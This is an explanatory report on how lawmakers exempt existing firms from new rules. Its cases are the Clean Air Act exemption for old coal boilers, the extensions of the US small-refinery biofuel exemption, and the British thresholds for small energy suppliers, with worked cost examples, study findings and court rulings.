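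Congress tightened the rules in 1977 by creating New Source Review, which requires companies to get a permit before building a major source of pollution. New coal boilers at large power stations also had to remove up to 90% of their potential sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber to clean the exhaust gas. An existing plant kept its exemption until its owner made a "major modification", a change to the plant or its operation that significantly raised emissions. For sulphur dioxide, the threshold is 40 tons a year. European AI law has a similar trigger for ending the exemption of AI systems already on sale before its high-risk rules apply.

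Lawmakers thought a plant would last about thirty years. In 1977 Senator Howard Baker expected most of the 200 coal plants then over twenty years old to close within 5 to 20 years. But *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) estimates that over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, when the youngest of them was about forty years old.

### Why strict limits on new plants kept old ones open

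A scrubber for a fairly small boiler of 100 megawatts cost between $25 million and $150 million to install, and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Suppose an old boiler costs $30 million a year to operate, and a new one would cost $27 million a year, including construction. The owner would replace the old one. But if the new boiler needs a $100 million scrubber, paying for it over thirty years at 7% interest and running it adds about $9.6 million a year. That raises the new boiler's cost to $36.6 million a year, so the owner keeps the exempt old one.

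The owner keeps the old boiler because only the new one has to meet the limit. If both needed scrubbers, the old boiler would cost at least $39.6 million a year and the owner would replace it. Economists call this incentive to keep old plants "new source bias", and it grows as the limit on new plants gets stricter.

Permits added to the difference between new and old plants. Between 2002 and 2014, getting a permit for a new coal boiler took an average of 496 days. In counties where the air failed federal standards, called nonattainment areas, a company generally also had to offset its new emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere.

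Whether stricter limits on new plants raise total pollution depends on what companies would have built without them. Heutel simulated American power plants from 1985 to 1995 with a model in which each owner weighs the cost of replacing a boiler against the value of its exemption. In the simulations, stricter limits reduced investment in new boilers but did not raise emissions, because companies built fewer coal boilers relative to cleaner oil and gas ones. The exemption covered 87% of boilers in 1985, and in the model, ending it that year would have cut 1995 emissions by 60%.

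### When a repair counts as a modification

Congress intended the modification trigger to stop owners from rebuilding old plants piece by piece. The law exempted routine maintenance, and utilities and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have argued ever since about what counts as routine. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) recounts the main disputes. In 1988 EPA decided that Wisconsin Electric's plan to overhaul several coal units would extend their lives and needed a permit, and a court agreed in 1990. Two years later EPA adopted a rule that allowed some efficiency improvements even if emissions rose because the plant had become more efficient or demand had grown.

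In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies over plant modifications going back 15 to 20 years, and brought a case against the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The government wanted the plants to install modern controls or close, and sought penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The utilities replied that replacing steam tubes and turbine blades was ordinary upkeep and that EPA had changed its interpretation. EPA said its interpretation had not changed and that the projects had increased the plants' capacity and extended their lives. Flatt and Connolly, in *‘Grandfathered’ Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control*, accuse some companies of intentionally evading the law, but also blame the incentives that the original exemption created.

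Detroit Edison gave the utilities a good example. In 2000 it proposed replacing failing turbine blades with a better design, which would have let the plant use less fuel per unit of electricity. A regional EPA official ruled that this was a major modification. The company avoided the new-plant requirements by agreeing not to run the plant more than before. But EPA's worry was also reasonable, because a more efficient old plant is cheaper to run, so its owner may run it for more hours and keep it open longer.

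In 2003 EPA tried to settle the question with a rule that let owners replace equipment without a permit if the work cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in a year. At that rate an owner could in principle rebuild an entire plant in five years and keep the exemption. A federal appeals court suspended the rule before it took effect, then struck it down in 2006 because it contradicted the plain wording of the Act.

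Bushnell and Wolfram tested how plants responded when enforcement became more likely in the late 1990s. They compared coal plants without scrubbers to plants with scrubbers, which had much less to lose if EPA called a repair a modification. Capital spending fell more at the plants without scrubbers. This supports the utilities' claim that enforcement discouraged investment, although some of the cancelled work may have been meant to extend plants' lives, which Congress wanted to discourage. Spending on operations and maintenance hardly changed, and fuel efficiency did not get measurably worse. These data therefore give little support to the claim by the National Coal Council, an industry body, that New Source Review was "the greatest current barrier" to efficiency at existing plants. The study is a preliminary draft, and the effects of postponed investment could take longer to appear.

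### Three federal changes in 2026

In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a change made to the modification test during President Trump's first term. The change lets an owner count emission reductions as well as increases in the first step of deciding whether a project needs a permit. If a project adds 100 tons of sulphur dioxide a year at one unit and removes 70 tons at another, the increase is 30 tons, below the 40-ton threshold. Under the stricter approach, the 100 tons alone would have led to a second test, which also counted other recent changes at the plant.

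Environmental groups called this a loophole for large polluters, while industry said the old test had stopped companies from making upgrades (Guillén, 2026, *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*). In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the court held that the groups had not shown the rule to be unlawful, but it left room for lawsuits over individual projects. The rule makes it easier to modernise an old plant without losing its exemption, which eases Detroit Edison's problem but also helps companies keep old plants running.

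In May 2026, EPA proposed another change, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*. It would let a company put up non-emitting structures before it has a permit for a new plant or major modification. This would shorten construction times without changing the pollution limits. It would help new entrants a little, because they need permits for everything they build. It could also put pressure on officials to approve a project on which a company has already spent heavily.

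The third change concerns greenhouse gases rather than sulphur dioxide. In September, EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants, including those for existing coal plants. It also repealed the carbon-capture standards for new gas plants that run most of the time and for coal plants undergoing a large modification, so an owner can now make such a modification to an old coal plant without meeting a carbon-capture standard. *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits* (Jones, 2026) reports that the repeal was due to take effect on 16 November and that opponents have sued. EPA has also proposed repealing its remaining greenhouse-gas limits for power plants. That would end new source bias for these gases without reducing pollution, because it would free both new and old plants from the limits.

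### How much longer the old boilers ran

Early studies of the exemption compared regions. Bushnell and Wolfram found that plants in tightly regulated areas were more likely to close than plants elsewhere, which seems to contradict new source bias. But a plant in a tightly regulated area was much less likely to close if the surrounding areas were tightly regulated too. This fits the theory, because its owner had nowhere cheap nearby to build a replacement. Bushnell and Wolfram call the evidence suggestive.

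The most thorough study is *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 working paper. One of the four researchers, the law professor Richard Revesz, had earlier co-written a book about the exemption and how it helped keep old coal plants running.

The researchers used federal records of individual boilers from 1985 to 2018 and hourly readings of output and emissions that begin in 1995. They also compiled every state's sulphur rules from 1976 to 2019 by hand, from state codes and old EPA documents. A strict state could force an exempt boiler to cut its emissions anyway, so a study that ignored state rules would underestimate the federal exemption's effect elsewhere. For boilers that opened soon after 1978, they sometimes had to make phone calls or search news reports to find out whether the exemption applied.

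The study compares exempt boilers with those under New Source Review, adjusting for their characteristics, location, year and other sulphur rules. Exempt boilers are older, and old boilers differ from new ones in many ways, so the effect of the exemption is hard to separate from that of age. The law's gradual expansion helps because it put some boilers of the same age under different rules. A large power-station boiler from 1982 needed a scrubber, but a factory boiler from the same year did not, because the rules reached new commercial and industrial boilers only after 1984. However, factories and power stations also use boilers differently.

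| Effect of the exemption | 2022 working paper | 2025 published study |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a boiler closes | 1.5 percentage points lower | 2.4 percentage points lower |
| Extra hours of operation a year | 787 | About 1,150 |
| Yearly damage from extra sulphur dioxide | Up to $65 billion | Up to $2.5 billion |

In the published study, the exemption lowers a boiler's annual chance of closing by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, 72 of every 100 boilers would still be running after twenty years with the exemption, compared with 44 without it. The extra 1,150 hours of operation a year equal 48 days. The working paper's 84% reduction in closures is not comparable with the 60%, because it is measured against the average closure rate of all boilers in the sample.

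Exempt boilers also polluted more for each hour they ran. Bialek and colleagues put the difference at 2.05 pounds of sulphur dioxide per megawatt of capacity, or about 720 tons a year for a 100-megawatt boiler running 7,000 hours. The roughly 500 boilers they studied, which belonged to investor-owned utilities, factories and commercial sites, emitted 5.2 million tons in 1998. The researchers estimated that without the exemption, the total would have been 1.6 million tons lower. In the published study, they again attribute part of the damage to higher emission rates, along with later closures and longer hours.

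The damage estimate fell by 96% between the two versions, even though the estimated effects on closures and running hours grew. The reduction must come from the amount of pollution the researchers attribute to the exemption, the years they cover, or the harm they assign to each ton. The $65 billion was for 1998, the year with the largest avoidable emissions, and works out at about $41,000 a ton in 2000 dollars. The researchers describe the calculation in the published study as conservative. They have replaced the $65 billion figure, and such a large revision suggests treating even the new one as a rough estimate.

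Other policies changed during the same years. A 1990 law required plants of any age to hold a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, which narrowed the gap between old and new boilers. The published study adjusts for such policies and still finds a large effect decades after Congress created the exemption. But at the closure rates above, about 44 in 100 old boilers would have lasted another twenty years anyway, so the study does not show that every old boiler survived because of the exemption.

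### Who breathed the extra pollution

People who lived near or downwind of the old coal plants breathed the extra sulphur dioxide and the particles it forms. Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption did less to prolong the boilers' lives and raise their emissions in states with strict sulphur rules and in nonattainment counties, where the air failed federal standards and federal law required states to keep improving it.

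The pollution also crossed state lines, so a state that was strict with its own plants could still receive a neighbour's sulphur. From the late 1960s many utilities built tall chimneys, which reduce pollution near the plant by spreading it over a wider area. By 2009 federal rules made plants in "upwind" states hold two permits for each ton they emitted, because their pollution was drifting into other states.

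Electricity customers probably received part of the benefit. For most of this period, regulators set prices to cover utilities' costs, so customers would have paid much of the cost of a scrubber. A household served by an old plant may have saved on its electricity bill while breathing worse air, but a household downwind with a different utility was exposed to the pollution without the saving. Companies that wanted to build new plants also lost, because they had to compete with incumbents that did not pay for scrubbers.

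### Utilities that prepared before the law arrived

Supporters of grandfathering often assume that a new rule takes firms by surprise. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with records of almost every fossil-fuel plant in the country. It compared coal plants in nonattainment counties, where state and local officials pressed even existing plants to cut pollution, with those in other counties.

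Nonattainment status reduced plants' productivity (the electricity they produced from a given amount of fuel, labour and equipment) by 16%. The losses were concentrated in plants built before 1963, the year Congress passed an earlier Clean Air Act, which first gave the federal government power to control air pollution. Officials barely enforced it, but utilities seem to have taken it as a warning. Newer plants had taller chimneys and better dust filters, and by 1970 utilities were designing many of them to accept sulphur controls later. Utilities also became less likely to build in counties with pollution monitors.

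When Clay and colleagues started the data in the mid-1960s instead of earlier, the effect became too small to distinguish from zero, because utilities had already started adapting by then. Studies of other exemptions could have the same problem if they begin measuring only when a law takes effect.

About half of the industry's productivity loss disappeared because production moved from old plants to more productive ones that opened after 1972. Clay and colleagues found this shift where local regulators pushed old plants to clean up. Their result is compatible with that of Bialek-Gregory and colleagues, who studied a different policy and found that exempting old plants from the federal limits kept old boilers open longer.

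### Should the law protect past investments?

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues that past compliance can justify an exemption. Suppose a factory's existing scrubber prevents $8 million of harm a year, and a new model would prevent $9 million at a cost of $1.5 million a year. A company building a new factory should install the new model, because the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. The existing factory would pay the same $1.5 million to prevent only $1 million more harm, so society is better off if it keeps the old scrubber.

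The argument depends on equipment or training that lasts. A company can change how often it inspects a tank for leaks at any time, so past inspections do not justify an exemption from a new inspection rule.

Many old power plants fit Shavell's example badly because they had no scrubber. Requiring one would have prevented most of their sulphur pollution, not just the last tenth. Shavell's argument can extend to firms that started before there was any rule, since adding equipment to a finished plant is still expensive. But Shavell considers the power-plant exemption problematic because it lasts so long and lets owners maintain and substantially modify dirty plants without losing it.

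Michael Graetz, Louis Kaplow and Daniel Shaviro are more sceptical of grandfathering in general. They think firms should expect laws to change and plan for it, and that an exemption removes their reason to do so. A utility choosing a design in 1968 would have gained nothing by leaving space for a scrubber if it had known that Congress would never require one. Clay and colleagues found that utilities did prepare when they expected regulation, which supports this view.

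Shavell replies that the sceptics are right only where firms pay for all the harm they cause. The existing factory in the example would then compare $1 million of additional harm with the $1.5 million cost of replacing its scrubber, and keep the old one without needing an exemption. Under a fixed standard the factory can't make that choice, so lawmakers have to decide whether replacement is worth the cost. This is a good argument for exempting equipment that already works well, but exemptions still give firms an incentive to build carelessly just before a new standard.

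Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz argued in 2007 that New Source Review had extended the lives of existing boilers, which complicates both positions. Exempting a plant with five years left does more harm than expected if it leads the owner to run the plant for another thirty. A firm that anticipates reform may also keep its old plants instead of building cleaner ones if it expects another exemption.

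### A time limit that both sides could accept

Shavell's reasoning implies a limit based on how long the plant will keep running. Ignoring interest, a plant should install the equipment if its remaining life is longer than:

Installation cost ÷ (harm prevented each year − yearly running cost)

If a scrubber costs $100 million to install and $1.5 million a year to run, and prevents $12 million of harm a year, it breaks even after about nine and a half years. Lawmakers could let each owner choose between closing the plant within that time and installing a scrubber. The closing date would have to be binding, because the calculation fails if the owner can extend the plant's life later.

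The sceptics would care more about what the firm knew when it invested. A thirty-year rolling exemption, matching the plant life that lawmakers expected, would have ended in 1985 for a plant that opened in 1955 and in 2000 for one that opened in 1970. The owner of the 1955 plant could hardly have foreseen federal sulphur limits. The owner of the 1970 plant had seven years' warning after the 1963 Act, so the sceptics would allow it a much shorter exemption or none. They would also want lawmakers to announce the exemption's time limit before firms invest and refuse to extend it.

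A fixed end date would also prevent many of the arguments over turbine blades, since a repair could no longer prolong the exemption. Owners could improve a plant's efficiency without risking having to buy a scrubber right away. They would still have reason to neglect maintenance in the exemption's last few years, or to lobby for more time.

The sulphur permits that Congress created in 1990 offered another way to protect past investments. The government gave owners of existing plants free permits based on how much fuel the plants had burned from 1985 to 1987, and owners kept receiving them even after closing a plant. Bialek and colleagues conclude that these free permits probably did not influence when owners closed plants. An owner who shut an old boiler lost the boiler's exemption from New Source Review but could still sell the permits.

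## The small-refinery exemption from American biofuel rules

In 2005 Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard, which makes oil refiners add biofuels such as corn ethanol to the country's fuel supply. The law exempted small refineries until 2011, whereas Congress's exemption for old power plants had no end date. The original small-refinery exemption ended on time, but Congress had also let refineries ask for extensions and set no limit on how many they could have. In August 2026 EPA wholly or partly exempted 29 small refineries from their duties for 2025.

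### A duty that refiners can meet with credits

Each year EPA decides how much renewable fuel the country must use and divides that by the amount of gasoline and diesel it expects people to buy. Every refiner and importer multiplies the fuel it produces or imports by that percentage to find how much biofuel it owes. It can blend that much itself or buy credits from companies that have blended it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Holds Small Refineries Remain Eligible for Renewable Fuel Standard Exemptions* (2021). One credit represents a gallon of ethanol or its equivalent. At a standard of 15%, a refinery that makes 1 billion gallons of fuel a year owes 150 million credits, which would cost $150 million at a dollar each.

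A refinery is small if it processes an average of no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day over a calendar year. That limit is about 1.15 billion gallons a year, so a small refinery can still owe well over 100 million credits. The threshold applies to the plant, not its owner. EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) points out that large multinationals own many of the small refineries, and no affiliation rule excludes them.

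A refinery also loses its eligibility entirely once it processes more than 75,000 barrels a day. The EPA rejected one refinery's petition for 2025 because the plant had exceeded the limit that year. A refinery processing 76,000 barrels a day could regain the right to apply by cutting its output by little more than 1%.

### How the extensions multiplied

The law offered two kinds of extension after the blanket exemption. The first gave at least two more years to any refinery that a Department of Energy (DOE) study found would suffer "disproportionate economic hardship". The second lets a small refinery petition EPA "at any time" on the same grounds. EPA generally grants these extensions for one year at a time, but a refinery can reapply every year.

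DOE's first study, in 2009, found that no small refinery would suffer disproportionate hardship, because all could buy credits in a competitive market. Congress then told DOE to redo the study and consult small refineries. The second study, in 2011, assumed that refineries that bought credits might pay more than those that blended biofuel. DOE scored each refinery on whether the programme burdened it more than the rest of the industry and whether this threatened its viability. Fourteen refineries scored above the threshold on both measures and had their exemptions extended by two years. EPA also granted petitions from ten others for 2011 and nine for 2012.

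In December 2015 Congress made relief easier to get, again without amending the exemption itself. In a statement accompanying a spending law, it told DOE to recommend a 50% exemption for any refinery that scored above the threshold on either measure. It added that a refinery could suffer hardship and still be profitable. EPA gave full exemptions to refineries for which DOE had recommended half.

| Petitions and extensions | Outcome |
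|---|---|
| For 2011 and 2012 | 24 refineries exempt, then 23 |
| For 2015 | 7 exempt |
| For 2017 | 35 exempt |
| For 2016–2023, decided in 2022 and 2023 | EPA denied 131 petitions |
| For 2016–2024, decided in August 2025 | 63 full exemptions, 77 partial, 35 petitions without relief |
| For 2021–2024, decided in November 2025 and early August 2026 | 3 full, 14 partial, 5 without relief |
| For 2025, decided on 31 August 2026 | 18 full, 11 partial, 5 without relief |

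The first Trump administration granted the 2017 exemptions. Under President Biden, EPA denied petitions on the grounds that every refinery recovers the cost of its credits from its customers. In August 2025, with Trump back in office, EPA decided 175 petitions at once and granted at least partial relief on 140 (EPA, 2025). It decided smaller batches in November (EPA, 2025) and in August 2026 (Heller, 2026, *EPA allows new exemptions from biofuel mandate*). Since August 2025, EPA has granted relief on 186 of the 231 petitions it has decided, about four in five.

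A court ruling, as well as the change of president, led to the reversal. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 2022 denials, so EPA would have had to reconsider those petitions under any administration. EPA now grants half an exemption to most refineries that pass one of DOE's two thresholds and a full exemption to most that pass both.

### Can anyone extend an exemption that has lapsed?

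Only seven refineries were exempt for 2015, so most of the 35 exempt for 2017 had let at least one exemption lapse. Biofuel producers argued that the law did not allow refineries to regain a lapsed exemption, and they challenged the exemptions of three refineries, two for 2016 and one for 2017. EPA treats petitioners' names as confidential, so the producers had to use news reports and company filings to work out which refineries were exempt.

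A federal appeals court agreed with the producers that an exemption must exist before anyone can extend it. None of the three refineries had been exempt in every earlier year, so there was no exemption to extend. The court thought this reading would steer small refineries towards compliance over time.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *HollyFrontier Cheyenne Refining v. Renewable Fuels Association*. Writing for the majority, Justice Gorsuch reasoned that people often use "extension" for something that has already run out. A student can ask for an extension after missing a deadline, and Congress had extended coronavirus benefits after they lapsed. The phrase "at any time" also suggested that a refinery did not have to apply every year. The ruling gave refineries a right to apply for extensions, "if not always receive" them, as Sidley's *Supreme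 Court Rules in Favor of Small Refinery Exemption* (2021) quotes it.

Justice Barrett argued in dissent that EPA "cannot 'extend' an exemption that a refinery no longer has", as quoted by Courthouse News. She accepted that the majority's meaning of "extend" was possible but did not think it was the ordinary one. The majority and the dissenters otherwise used much the same method, according to SCOTUSblog's *In dispute over renewable fuels, justices unravel extensions of exemptions*. They relied on dictionaries, other laws and everyday speech, and would not guess what Congress had been trying to achieve.

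Suppose a refinery was exempt until 2012, complied for three years and then petitioned for an exemption for 2016. Under the majority's reading it could apply, but under the dissent's it was permanently ineligible. Only seven refineries were exempt for 2015, so the dissent's reading would have left at most seven eligible from then on, and that number could only have fallen as refineries dropped out. At least 28 of the 35 exemptions for 2017 would have been unlawful.

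But even the dissent's reading would not have guaranteed an end to the exemptions. Gorsuch pointed out that a refinery exempt every year could have renewed indefinitely, which would be odd for a sunset clause. That reading would also have discouraged compliance, because a refinery that bought its credits in one good year would have lost any chance of relief in later bad years.

The 2011 end date still excludes newcomers, so Congress's temporary relief has in effect grandfathered incumbents that filed the required paperwork. EPA accepts petitions only from refineries that received the original blanket exemption, and the appeals court in Washington has upheld this condition. A refinery that opened in 2014 can never qualify, however small it is. EPA also rejected a petition for 2025 because the refinery had not sent a letter confirming its size in the programme's early years.

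### Who makes up for the exempt refineries

An exemption reduces the demand for biofuel unless EPA assigns the missing share to other companies. It can do this by raising the percentage that everyone else must meet:

Percentage = renewable fuel required ÷ (all gasoline and diesel − exempt gasoline and diesel)

EPA takes exempt fuel out of the formula if it has already granted the exemptions, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains. Since 2020 it has also had a method for estimating exemptions it has yet to grant. Before that, according to EPA (2026), it did not account for those, so every exemption reduced the total.

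Suppose a country uses 100 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel, of which small refineries make 10 billion. The country requires 15 billion gallons of biofuel, and credits cost a dollar each.

| | No exemptions | Exemptions without reassignment | Exemptions with reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage standard | 15% | 15% | 16.7% |
| Credits owed by small refineries | 1.5 billion | 0 | 0 |
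| Credits owed by everyone else | 13.5 billion | 13.5 billion | 15 billion |
| Total biofuel required | 15 billion gallons | 13.5 billion gallons | 15 billion gallons |

Without reassignment, biofuel producers lose up to 1.5 billion gallons of sales, and farmers sell them fewer crops. The refiners still covered pay no more than before, and may pay less, because small refineries need fewer credits, which lowers the price.

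With reassignment, biofuel producers and farmers keep their market, and the covered companies pay $1.5 billion more, the same amount the small refineries save. A refiner that makes 5 billion gallons would owe 833 million credits instead of 750 million. The additional credits would cost it $83 million, which it would try to recover from drivers, much as larger British energy suppliers charge their own customers for the cost of small suppliers' exemptions.

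The Fueling American Jobs Coalition, which speaks for refiners, argues that reassignment is unnecessary. In a statement published in AgriNews' *EPA proposes reallocation of SRE volumes* (2026), it says ethanol blending held steady in 2018 even though EPA did not reassign that year's exemptions. This is weak evidence that biofuel producers lost nothing, because blending might have grown faster without the exemptions and ethanol is only part of the market. Under the 2026 standards, about 42% of the renewable fuel must be "advanced" biofuel, which includes diesel made from plant oils but not ordinary corn ethanol.

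### Do small refineries bear the cost of their credits?

Small refineries argue that the programme puts them at a disadvantage because many cannot blend biofuel and so have to buy the credits that larger rivals get by blending. A small refinery may also earn thinner margins than the industry average, sell into an area where few customers want biofuel, or struggle to borrow money for blending equipment. DOE's scoring takes all of these into account.

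EPA's research since 2015 suggests that small refineries face little real disadvantage from having to buy credits. Suppose a company buys a gallon of ethanol for $2.50 and receives a credit worth $1 with it. Competition forces the company to price its blended fuel as though the ethanol had cost $1.50, so it gives up a dollar for the credit, just as a refinery that buys one does. All refiners then add the cost of credits to the price of their gasoline and diesel. With a 15% standard and credits at $1 each, this adds 15 cents a gallon, which small refineries can charge too.

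If this is right, an exempt refinery gets a windfall, because it still sells at the higher market price but no longer has to buy the credits. A refinery that makes 1 billion gallons would earn an extra $150 million. Drivers would not pay less, because the companies still covered by the rules set the price.

Neither DOE study considered that refineries might recover their costs in this way. Several small refineries, however, cite a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, as evidence that they pay more for credits than others do. EPA and DOE disputed the report.

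The appeals court found in 2024 that EPA had not shown that each small refinery recovers its full cost. One reason is that a refinery might sell its gasoline in March, when credits cost $1, and buy the credits in November at $1.50. EPA had assumed that refineries would buy credits steadily as they sold fuel, but the law does not require them to. A year later the same court accepted that refiners can generally pass on the cost across the market as a whole.

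EPA now says it lacks the detailed local prices needed to measure how much of its compliance cost each refinery recovers. It therefore relies on DOE's scoring, whose viability measure assumes that a refinery recovers nothing, and concedes that this probably overstates the cost. A remote refinery with unusual competitors may well suffer hardship. But EPA found hardship at 29 of the 32 eligible refineries that applied for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its own finding that refiners usually recover the cost.

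### Reassigning the exemptions of 2023 to 2025

EPA considered reassigning anywhere from none to all of the recent exemptions, according to Neeley's *EPA finalizes Renewable Fuel Standard volumes* (2026). In March 2026 it decided to reassign 70% of the exemptions for 2023 to 2025. EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026) added 0.99 billion credits to the 2026 total and 1.04 billion to the 2027 total. These figures imply that about 0.87 billion credits were not reassigned, at the expense of biofuel producers and farmers. American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, a refiners' trade group, asked a court to review the rule in May in its *Petition for Review* (2026).

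In its March rule, EPA assumed that exemptions for 2025 would total 990 million credits. In August it granted 1.76 billion, and attributed the increase to more applications and changes in refineries' finances. By then companies had already blended the biofuel for 2025, so the extra 770 million credits were left over. Refiners could use them in later years in place of newly made biofuel.

In October EPA proposed to reassign all 770 million RINs (biofuel credits), either half in 2026 and half in 2027 or all in 2027. These proportions appear in EconoTimes' *Fuel Retailers Urge EPA To Finalize 770 Million-RIN Biofuel Plan* (2026).

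| Proposal | Standard for 2026 | Standard for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 15.71% | 16.01% |
| All in 2027 | 15.50% | 16.23% |

A refiner with steady output would owe almost the same number of credits over the two years under either option. But the equal split would raise the duty for 2026 after refiners had sold nearly all of that year's fuel, too late to charge those customers more. Putting everything in 2027 would give refiners time to include the cost in their prices.

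EPA expects either option to add less than a cent to the price of a gallon. The percentages imply that about 171 billion gallons will be subject to the standard in 2027. Spread over those gallons, 770 million credits would add 0.45 cents a gallon at $1 each and 0.9 cents at $2, so EPA's estimate is plausible unless credits become much more expensive. The Fueling American Jobs Coalition warns that the programme already adds 30 to 40 cents a gallon, but that figure covers the whole programme and is of little use for estimating the cost of this reassignment.

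The Renewable Fuels Association, which represents ethanol producers, considers most of the 2025 exemptions unjustified but supports reassigning them. Fuel retailers also want EPA to finish the rule quickly. The comment period closed on 4 December 2026, and EPA has not yet chosen between the options.

EPA's decisions can create or remove hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of demand for credits, so advance knowledge of a decision is valuable. In August the agency complained that misleading reports had caused sharp swings in credit prices, and raised concerns about insider information and market manipulation. DOE is reviewing how it uses the 2011 scoring method for future petitions. Under current law, small refineries that received the original exemption can keep applying for as long as the programme lasts.

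## Small energy suppliers in Great Britain exempt from social and environmental charges

While American refineries were winning new extensions, the British government was phasing out a similar exemption for small energy suppliers, in steps it announced in advance. Suppliers buy gas and electricity wholesale and sell them to households, which have been free to choose their supplier since the 1990s. At the end of 2010 there were twelve suppliers, and six large companies served more than 90% of customers.

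The government makes suppliers carry out part of its social and environmental policy and recover the cost from their customers. Under the Warm Home Discount, which began in 2011, suppliers take a fixed sum off the energy bills of poorer households. The sum was £140 in 2018 and rose to £150 in 2022. Under the Energy Company Obligation (ECO) and the programmes before it, suppliers pay for insulation and other improvements that make homes cheaper to heat. Ministers set the total obligation across all suppliers, according to *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

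### Why the threshold rose to 250,000

Until 2011, a supplier had to join the insulation programmes once it had more than 50,000 gas customers or 50,000 electricity customers. Only the six large companies had that many. They had the advantage of long-standing customers who rarely switched, while small suppliers had to compete for people who shopped around and might soon leave. The energy department, DECC, feared that the threshold discouraged small suppliers from growing.

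DECC's *Consultation on raising the threshold for energy supplier participation* (2011) put the cost of the programmes at about 3% of a customer's bill. Two small suppliers told DECC that insulation would cost them at least 50% more per customer than it cost a large supplier, even if they hired a contractor. Both had an interest in giving a high figure, and DECC could not check it because no supplier was then operating just above the threshold.

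DECC's *Helping small energy suppliers join government environmental and social programmes*, published in December 2010, proposed a threshold of 100,000 accounts, with a home that bought both gas and electricity counted as two. This would have changed almost nothing, because nine in ten customers of small suppliers bought both fuels, so the old threshold was already equivalent to about 95,000 accounts. DECC later settled on 250,000.

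Two suppliers were approaching the old threshold. One expected to exceed it only slightly, and could delay that growth until after the December 2011 customer count, which would determine its duties for 2012. The other expected to reach about 180,500 accounts. At a large company's cost per account, the main insulation programme would cost it £3.12 million a year, or £4.68 million if the 50% premium was right. This supplier told DECC there was an even chance it would stop taking new customers to avoid the duty.

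This made the benefit hard to estimate. If the supplier would have kept growing anyway, a higher threshold saved it the £1.56 million premium but did little for competition. If the supplier would have limited its growth, a higher threshold helped competition but saved no money, since the supplier would never have paid the premium. DECC averaged the two cases to get a saving of about £0.7 million. It did not estimate the gain from competition, which it expected to be small.

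DECC did not raise the threshold for a third duty, which required large suppliers to run feed-in tariffs that pay people for generating their own renewable electricity. The threshold stayed at 50,000 electricity customers because small suppliers already received £30 to £35 more per generator than large ones to cover their higher administrative costs. DECC received no evidence that the scheme was holding back growth. Where the problem is a fixed cost, compensating small firms can work as well as exempting them, and the duty is still carried out.

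### The threshold comes back down

| Date | Duty | Size at which a supplier had to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | Insulation | 50,000 gas or 50,000 electricity customers |
| April 2011 | Rebate | 250,000 accounts |
| July 2011 | Insulation | 250,000 accounts |
| March 2019 | Insulation | 150,000 accounts |
| 2019/20 | Rebate | 200,000 accounts |
| 2020/21 | Rebate | 150,000 accounts |
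| 2022/23 | Rebate | 50,000 accounts |
| 2023/24 | Rebate | 1,000 accounts |

DECC planned no review of the insulation threshold because the programmes it applied to were due to end in 2012. ECO then replaced those programmes, and the threshold stayed at 250,000 until March 2019. The exemption therefore lasted more than seven years, although DECC's assessment had covered a period of about eighteen months.

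Ministers announced the first cuts to the rebate threshold in June 2018, in the UK government's *Households with smaller energy suppliers to benefit from £140 Warm Home Discount*. They argued that a poor household's right to the rebate should not depend on its choice of supplier, and that the newer suppliers had matured. They kept the threshold at 250,000 for the coming winter and lowered it over the next two years to give suppliers time to prepare. They warned that it might later fall to or near zero.

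By 2022 the fixed-cost argument had become weaker. Suppliers had had to take and check applications from many of the households that claimed the rebate. *Warm Home Discount* (2022), published by BEIS, the ministry then responsible for energy, set out reforms under which the government would match its records with suppliers' customer lists and find most eligible households automatically. Some suppliers told BEIS that running the scheme would no longer burden small companies disproportionately. Seven in ten respondents supported each of the last two cuts to the threshold, and several opponents wanted no threshold at all. BEIS kept a threshold of 1,000 accounts to protect the newest entrants, but the scheme would still cover 99.99% of the market.

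### The cliff at 250,000 accounts

Suppose a duty costs a supplier £40 a year per account and applies to all its accounts once it has 250,000. A supplier with 249,999 accounts pays nothing, but adding one more would cost it £10 million a year.

The actual jump in cost was smaller. Centrica's *Levelling the playing field* put the two duties at around £40 a year for most households, about £12 for the rebate and £30 for insulation. Centrica owns British Gas, one of the large suppliers, and stood to gain if its smaller rivals lost their exemption. Its figure is per household, and a household that buys both gas and electricity counts as two accounts, so the cost per account was about £21. The full cost at 250,000 accounts was therefore a little over £5 million.

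The government also tapered the insulation duty. *Creating a level playing field*, by another large supplier, ScottishPower, describes how exempt companies' cost advantage shrank as they grew from 250,000 to 500,000 customers and their duty rose. The table uses Centrica's figures and assumes that a supplier's total insulation cost rose in a straight line over that range, while the rebate applied in full from the start of that range.

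| Accounts | Yearly cost with no taper | Yearly cost with insulation tapered |
|---|---|---|
| 249,999 | £0 | £0 |
| 250,000 | £5.25 million | £1.5 million |
| 375,000 | £7.9 million | £6 million |
| 500,000 | £10.5 million | £10.5 million |

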